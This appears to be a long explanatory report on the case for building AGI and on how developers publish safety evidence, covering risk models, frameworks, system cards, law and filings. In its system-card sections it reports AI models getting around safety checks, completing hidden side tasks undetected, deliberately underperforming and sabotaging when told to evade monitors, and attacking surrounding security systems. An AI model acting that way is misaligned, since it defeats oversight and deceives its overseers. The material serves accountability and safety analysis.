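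These difficulties show that one company can't prevent AGI by staying out, but they leave open whether governments acting together could. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Being unable to stop the race alone may give a company a reason to enter it, but that is just as good a reason to support a treaty ending the race.

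### Does a careful competitor lower the risk?

Suppose others would build AGI anyway. Amodei then claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be "if we didn't exist". Whether that is true depends on two opposing effects. The company's safety work, including whatever its rivals copy, cuts the risk of catastrophe by some share s. Its presence also makes competition faster, which raises the risk by some share a. The company makes no difference overall when

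(1 − s)(1 + a) = 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk without the company is 10% and its safety work cuts that by a fifth, to 8%. If the company also speeds up competition, and this raises the risk by a quarter, the risk returns to 10%. If competition raises it by only a tenth, the risk ends up at 8.8%, and the company has reduced it overall. If competition raises it by 40%, the risk is 11.2%, and the world would have been safer without the company. In general, if safety work cuts the risk by a fraction s, the company breaks even when competition raises the risk by s/(1 − s). That is 11% when s is 10%, 25% when s is 20%, and 100% when s is 50%. If a company's safety work reduces the risk only modestly, even a small increase from competition can cancel the benefit.

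The size of s depends on how good the work is and who adopts it. If a technique halves the risk from every developer that uses it, but those developers account for two fifths of the total risk, s is 20%. The value of s could even be negative. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) points out that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer that had held back a system as too risky might release it once a borrowed technique made it somewhat safer.

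The race to the top works only if companies respond strongly to each other. If losing a few recruits makes a company change its safety practices, losing customers to a better model should make it speed up. This makes it hard to argue that *a* is close to zero because rivals are already going as fast as they can and one more company wouldn't speed them up. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

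On the other side, Amodei says that recruits' choices influence rival companies, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. These claims are plausible, but they are his own account, and a rival can adopt a practice without reducing its risk by much.

He gives no figure for s or a in making this case, and the other developers' rationales described above contain none either. A commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* recalled Amodei putting the chance that his technology could end human civilisation at around 25%. Even if that is still his view, the figure is a total, so nobody can work out from it how much of the risk Anthropic adds or removes.

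In an October 2026 open letter to researchers he had trained or who had trained on his work, Bengio wrote that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave the frontier companies. He thinks safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks.

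A wave of departures would reduce *a* if it slowed the companies down, but it would also reduce *s* if less careful people took over the work. Bengio doesn't estimate which effect would be larger, so his case is no better quantified than the one he is answering. His alternative is LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. As its founder, Bengio has an interest in recruiting for LawZero, though it has no shareholders.

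### Does rivalry between countries justify it?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both want democracies to lead in AI. This assumes that whoever builds AGI will control it, since a democracy would gain nothing by building AGI first and then losing control of it. Bengio rejects the argument about China because, he says, neither the US nor China is prepared to build AI safely, and nor are any of the companies. He adds that each American company makes a similar argument about the others, claiming that only it would deploy AI morally, and these claims can't all be true. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain whoever builds superintelligence. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a democracy builds it first.

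The argument is stronger if AI can be controlled. One commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* thought China was less likely than some other states to kill everyone by accident, and therefore more likely to build a superintelligence that made Communist Party rule permanent. Alignment research wouldn't prevent that and might help cause it. People who expect alignment to go fairly well therefore have the most reason to worry about China.

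A lead also gives the front-runner time to pause for extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive among the several he considers. Nobody has to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead amounts to a few months. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, he suggests, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

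Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and he applauds the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. This is more defensible than simply racing. Still, a lead improves safety only if its holder slows down before losing it, so a company that keeps going at full speed to stay ahead gets no safety benefit from its lead.

### Do safety researchers have to build frontier models?

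*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* accepts the need to study large models as one reason that makes the attempt more reasonable, but only if something else means even bigger models are coming soon. Otherwise, the simplest way to avoid having to align the bigger models is not to build them. So this argument, too, needs the premise that others will go ahead.

The best support for it is what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". Until AGI exists, researchers have to study its weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it in a constrained environment, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up the safety work. He supposes that safety research would advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for perhaps a year, and then return to something like its earlier pace as researchers ran out of easy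 problems.

These rates are assumptions that nobody can measure before such a system exists. If they are roughly right, they justify building the system, withholding it from release and studying it. They don't justify selling it straight away, or starting on a larger one before researchers have learned what they can from the first. Amodei's remark that current models are a gold mine of information about alignment is likewise a reason to spend longer on them. Someone has to train frontier models before anyone can study them, but that doesn't mean every company worried about safety has to train its own.

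### What would delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AGI would cure most diseases, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented. Whether preventing those deaths justifies a risk of killing everyone depends on how much people would gain, how they feel about taking risks, and whose lives count.

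In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones models the trade-off between consumption growth and the risk of ending the world. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year, but has a chance δ of ending the world in each year of use. Each extra year of use therefore adds g to consumption but carries an expected loss of δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. In this model, society should keep running the AI until v reaches g/δ.

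With δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so v can rise from 6 to 10 before the AI stops being worth the risk. How long that takes depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion that also describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years. They would face a one-in-three chance of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, nobody should use the AI at all, because g/δ is 5, below v's starting value of 6. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the useful result is how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

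In a richer version, the AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when it is adopted. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is 2% growth and 100-year lives. He also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and a case where AI halves mortality so that people live to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
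|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Moderately risk-averse people would accept far more risk for longer life than for greater wealth. When γ is 2, going from fast growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while doubling the lifespan raises it by 24 points. The 25% risk that the forum commenter attributed to Amodei would be far too high if AI brought only growth, but just about acceptable if it also gave everyone another century of life.

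Jones leaves out two considerations that would make people more cautious. First, they might wait while safety research lowers the risk. Second, many people think human extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, but the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10% of the population. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to examine pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results included cases in which pausing was the best choice.

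Bostrom gets a much higher acceptable risk by considering only people alive now and assuming enormous gains in lifespan. He compares AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone, so on these assumptions any risk below about 97% would be worth taking.

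That calculation compares launching now with never launching, and few critics want never. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. He therefore also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version, waiting is worthwhile as long as the current risk is above

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk every year, the threshold is about 19%. People facing a 10% risk should launch at once, and people facing a 50% risk should wait about nine years. If researchers remove only 2% a year, the threshold rises to 54%, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by less. At that rate, even people facing a 99% risk should wait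 only 30 years before launching, when the chance of extinction would still be above 50%.

Few people would agree to that, and it follows mainly from the assumption of 1,400-year lives. If the gain were only 20 years, the same formula would give a threshold of about 6% instead of 19%. Bostrom also tries versions that account for impatience, a better quality of life after AGI and the diminishing value of extra years. In most of them, he still finds that long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He stops short of recommending a policy, because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban.

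The answer depends as much on whose interests are counted as on the numbers. In both models, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because they have more to gain and less to lose. Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick, who may not live to see a safer launch. A commenter on the 2023 forum post objected that the benefits of AGI will still be there in 20 years. That is true for humanity as a whole, but someone who is 85 now would probably not live to receive them.

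Counting future generations can weaken the case for building AGI. Jones finds that as people give more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, unless AI also extends lives, in which case the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out. In his preface to the forum version, Bostrom writes that he had planned to cover them but might never do so. A reader there objected that even people alive now care about more than their own remaining years, since they also want happy lives for their children and don't want the world to end.

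Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a belief in technological determinism, the idea that the speed of AI progress determines what happens to society. Kapoor and his colleagues expect people and organisations to control the pace of change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs, delaying AI by a year might not delay cures by a full year.

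This weakens the case for hurrying more than it weakens the case for caution, because AI agents can break into computers without waiting for the clinical trials that new drugs need. Kapoor and colleagues think society should prepare for such dangers mainly by becoming more resilient, with alignment as only one defence among many.

### Who agreed to this, and who profits?

Bostrom's surgical patient can refuse the operation, but nobody has asked the public whether it accepts the risk of building AGI. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In a speech at the UN Security Council, Bengio called uncontrolled AI a threat that none of the Council's members would choose. Buying a chatbot subscription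 isn't consent to a risk of extinction, and the risk also falls on people who have never used a chatbot.

OpenAI answers that gradual release gives society time to respond. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. Companies could also reply that delay would harm people who never agreed to it, such as those with fatal diseases.

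No AI policy could have everyone's consent, so it is reasonable to demand a legitimate way of deciding instead. Laws would provide one, but the companies are going ahead before those laws exist, and Bengio doesn't expect enough regulation in time even though the companies ask for it. Bostrom finds that the old and sick should want AGI sooner than the young and secure, which strengthens the objection to companies going ahead on their own. When people's interests conflict like this, a company can't settle the matter by working out what is good for humanity on average.

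The people now deciding whether to build AGI also stand to gain from it. Karpf observes that Amodei wants to slow the AI race while his own company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Some commenters on the 2023 post suspected more personal motives, such as wanting immortality technology to arrive in time for the chief executive to use it.

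A conclusion can be true even if the person drawing it stands to gain from it. Amodei has delayed a model at some cost, and Anthropic's critics have their own causes and organisations to promote. But emotional attachment to one's work can also distort judgement, as money can. Bengio says he played down the dangers for years because he loved his work and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm. Developers' leaders have both motives, which is a good reason for someone else to check their estimates of the risk.

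### Should developers state their reasons more explicitly?

*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* says that building AGI without knowing how to control it is a very bad idea, though certain circumstances could make it more reasonable. It asks each company to say publicly that AGI is dangerous and could cause human extinction, and that the company is building it only because of a specific situation, which the company should describe. It also asks companies to name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make them strongly consider stopping.

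One commenter also wanted numbers, and mocked up a page on which a company put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at 10%, and the chance of its own AI doing so within five years at 3%. Another thought a company that published such a page would lose a lot of business to competitors that didn't. A third replied that Amodei had already given an alarming figure in public without any obvious damage to Anthropic. Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risks makes the commercial objection look even weaker. Another commenter had a more basic objection, and doubted that the companies actually wish they didn't have to build AGI.

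A later review on the post's page concluded that no company had done what the post asked, and that Anthropic's *Core views* didn't qualify. Amodei's 2026 essays come closer, but he doesn't say what observation would trigger his promise to stop if Anthropic lost faith in safe AI. OpenAI's old Charter did describe something like such an observation, but it would have triggered a promise to assist a rival, not to stop building.

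### Which premises can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check parts of the race-to-the-top argument from public records. They can date each company's safety practices, see who copied whom, and ask whether the copied version was as strict as the original. Release dates offer some evidence of whether one company's launches speed up its rivals. A company that repeatedly releases a model soon after a competitor does may be hurrying, but only its internal plans would show whether it had meant to wait longer. Researchers can also estimate how far apart companies and countries are in AI development, and check whether the most useful safety findings came from the largest models of their time.

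Other premises are forecasts, such as that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does, that a treaty would fail, or that AI will extend lives by centuries. A company's internal documents can't prove these, but outsiders can still insist that its forecasts be consistent with each other. For example, a company that expects AI to advance too fast for anyone to control should be less confident that it can make the risks very small.

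Whether future generations count and how much risk a few people may impose on everyone else are questions of value. The right γ for a decision about extinction is also partly a question of value. An auditor can't verify an answer to any of these questions, but a company could at least publish the highest risk of catastrophe it would accept and the benefits it expects in return. Readers could then compare that limit with the company's own estimate of the risk.

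## What do developers publish to show that their systems are safe?

Anthropic describes the risk from its models in words such as "low" and "very low". OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither wording gives a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, so readers have to look at the evidence and reasoning behind these judgments.

Developers publish their safety evidence in several kinds of documents. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes that model's tests, limits and safeguards. A risk report presents the developer's argument about the risk from all its models, including unreleased ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

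### Safety frameworks

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea of these frameworks with METR in 2023, explains that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safety. If a company's own policy says it can't safely train a model with a certain ability until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to build those protections.

The rules depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or other action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four:

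- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls this CB-1.
- A model can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind (CB-2).
- An organisation relies so heavily on a model, and gives it so much access, that the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
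- Models can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

Anthropic defines the last threshold most precisely. Its models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. For example, if developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

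Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to put specific protections in place at each capability level. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which is a version of the counterfactual argument.

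For automated research, Anthropic's own plans fall well short of its recommendations for the industry. It plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse a model, and that even the best-resourced states not bound by similar safety rules couldn't steal one and do great harm with it. So when Anthropic announces that it has reached the automated research threshold, outsiders can't infer that the recommended protections are in place.

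OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

### System cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable is the public version and Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with some help from outside organisations such as METR. It ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions might still be able to answer them. Trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation.

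Anthropic included unfavorable findings about its model. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic found the model getting around safety checks to finish users' tasks. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Even a clear score can leave a model's safety uncertain. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Those objections are reasonable, but they mean the test did not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold.

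System cards can also change after release. OpenAI (2026) logs changes to its card for GPT-6 Astra. On September 22, nearly three weeks after launch, it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

### Risk reports

A company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a system card for it, and risk reports are meant to cover that gap. Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 and its first regular one in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that new ones come out every three to six months.

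According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page August 2026 report covers three threats: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It explained in its September system card that it had become less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It also revealed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it was then selling.

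### Safety cases

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators may have to persuade a regulator that their plans are safe enough. Anthropic's risk reports follow a similar pattern in places. In its chapter on sabotage by Anthropic's own models, the February *Risk Report* (2026) makes one claim about what to expect from the models, based on earlier models and on what training rewards, and another about what Anthropic found when it tested their behaviour. The conclusion about risk is supposed to follow from these and the chapter's other claims.

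The important difference is that Anthropic can go ahead without a regulator accepting its conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

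### How OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI's decision to release Astra shows how a developer assesses a threat before launching a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) starts with two ways the model could do severe harm through hacking. Criminals or hostile states might use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model might attack them itself without permission.

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity ability if it can either find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

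OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

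Next, experts directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The published benchmark results come from a version with special access for security work, not the default product, so they are closer to the most the model can do.

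OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A successful test is easier to interpret than a failed one, because a model that has broken into a hardened browser has shown that it can. OpenAI still had to interpret the evidence to some extent, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and it describes expert tests on only two, and it chose the more cautious reading.

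The safeguards address the two routes to harm. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added classifiers (programs that detect dangerous activity) and gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. In tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

The remaining 8.5% could matter a great deal if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made five attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers may stop attempts that get past the refusals. OpenAI doesn't give in that post a combined success rate for all its defences.

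OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. In tests, it gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. The released product also uses classifiers that monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically.

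OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, describes the remaining risk. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but says it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating.

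OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer while it improved security. It then decided that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model on September 3. OpenAI gives numerical results for its tests, but it doesn't say what probability of severe harm or what success rate for attackers would have stopped the launch.

### Why "the model can't do it" becomes harder to argue

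Developers make two basic arguments that a model is safe enough. The inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone wanted it to. The safeguard argument is that the model might be able to, but protections will prevent it. Anthropic's September system card uses both for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, which covers known weapons, so it relies on safeguards for those. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, which covers new weapons, so for those it can also argue from inability.

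The inability argument goes like this:

1. To cause the harm, someone would need a model that can do certain difficult things.
2. If the model could do those things, the developer's tests would have revealed it.
3. The tests did not reveal it.
4. Therefore the model can't provide the help that the harm requires.

This argument is strong when it works because it holds even if criminals steal the model or get around its refusals. But as models improve, they pass more of the tests, and the third premise fails. The second premise also weakens, because capable models may be able to underperform on purpose, as Astra did when instructed to. Someone might also get more out of a model after release by using better tools than the testers had.

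Tests can become uninformative before anyone agrees that a model has reached a threshold. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning models scored too high for the tests to still establish a limit to their ability. Anthropic kept its rating of "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

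Results in biology are moving in the same direction. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an exercise from Anthropic's November system card in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't reached CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have persuaded Anthropic that it had. He also doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

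Anthropic's policy says that an argument about sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk of sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the company expects to need evidence about monitoring, restricted access and the model's tendency to deceive people.

Those safeguards have to work on every route to the model, all the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and revised its earlier rating of the risk from known weapons. Classifiers can pass every laboratory test and still be switched off in use, so a convincing safeguard argument needs records that the protections were running as well as evidence that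 they work.

### How other developers' documents compare

Other developers publish some of the same kinds of document, in varying detail. For the last four companies, this table lists the documents they had published by the end of 2025.

| Developer | Safety framework | Documents about individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, with four thresholds | System cards, plus risk reports covering all its models |
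| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, with High and Critical levels | System cards, with a log of later changes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, with "critical capability levels" | Model cards, and a separate report applying the framework to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, with moderate, high and critical risk levels | Model cards for its Llama models |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, with required scores on some tests | Model cards from Grok 4 onward |
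| DeepSeek | None of its own | Technical papers, including safety tests of its R1 model |

A precise threshold can still be weak. In its 2025 framework, xAI said it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a particular honesty test. This threshold is easier to check than Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a "strong argument", but a model that lied 49% of the time would still meet it.

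DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so outsiders can run their own tests without asking permission. But people who download a model can also remove its refusals and run it without classifiers. DeepSeek therefore can't rely on safeguards as much as a developer that keeps its weights private, so it has a greater need for evidence that its models can't cause the worst harms.

### What the documents leave out

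Even a 200-page system card may contain little about how the company built the model. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic withheld the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic describes the data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material, and the section on training has no figure for computing power. Without figures for computing power and efficiency, outsiders can't calculate whether progress has doubled in the sense Anthropic's threshold requires.

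Anthropic removes material from its risk reports before publishing them. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* says the company removed text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. METR and an internal review team saw the removed text, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

Developers publish some information late. The classifier gap ended in April 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until August 14, about four months later. The August report covered Anthropic's models only up to July 15, so its information about Model 2 was already a month old when the report came out.

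### What the law requires

Until 2025, developers mostly chose what to publish about catastrophic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks and describing the role of any outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and security details but have to explain why.

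California law requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, so this information doesn't automatically reach the public. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

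New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

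The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them, and since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Following a voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, but they publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act applies to all five.

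Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California and EU rules. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* distinguishes the Preparedness Framework, which guides the company's internal practices, from a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers specific legal duties. Because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, a company has some reason to limit what it promises in its legal document and put more ambitious promises elsewhere. It therefore helps to check which document contains a promise before relying on it.

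### Why a securities filing is different

Anthropic's S-1, a prospectus for people deciding whether to buy its shares, covers some of the same risks. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that warning about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic, because it helped the company look like the careful one. In a prospectus, these warnings become legal statements about what management believes could go wrong.

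Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Damages depend on how much investors lost, which for a large company could be far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, before the registration statement had taken effect, so the company could still change the text.

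Anthropic had already changed one important paragraph twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened in the past. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, so it has a legal reason to make that kind of correction.

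On November 10, Anthropic announced in the next version that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements can both be true because the card covers one model, while the filing covers where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who read only the company's safety documents could have missed the news.

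In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic made this determination, but it gives outsiders little information for checking the determination itself.

Legal liability also encourages companies to warn about too much. Shareholders are more likely to sue over a danger the company failed to mention than over one that never materialised, so a long list of risk factors doesn't show how likely any of them are. A filing is more useful for what a company admits about its past and plans. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In its safety policy, Anthropic treats the same process as a reason for stronger safeguards.

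## How can a reader without inside access test a published safety claim?

Outsiders can check whether a developer's published evidence supports its conclusion, even though they can't rerun its private tests. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) separates this check from the question of whether the model is safe, which usually depends on evidence outsiders can't inspect. The two can have different answers because a developer may argue badly for a true conclusion, or base a careful, well-organised document on a bad test.

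### Seven steps for reading a safety claim

1. Find the exact claim and its scope, including the qualifying words. One heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). "End-to-end" leaves room for AI to speed up many parts of the work, and Google's next heading acknowledges that AI is automating some of them. Check the document's date too, because developers edit. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its description of one of its commitments from "all future models" above a certain ability to "all future frontier models". The change matched the original commitment, but that one word narrows it.

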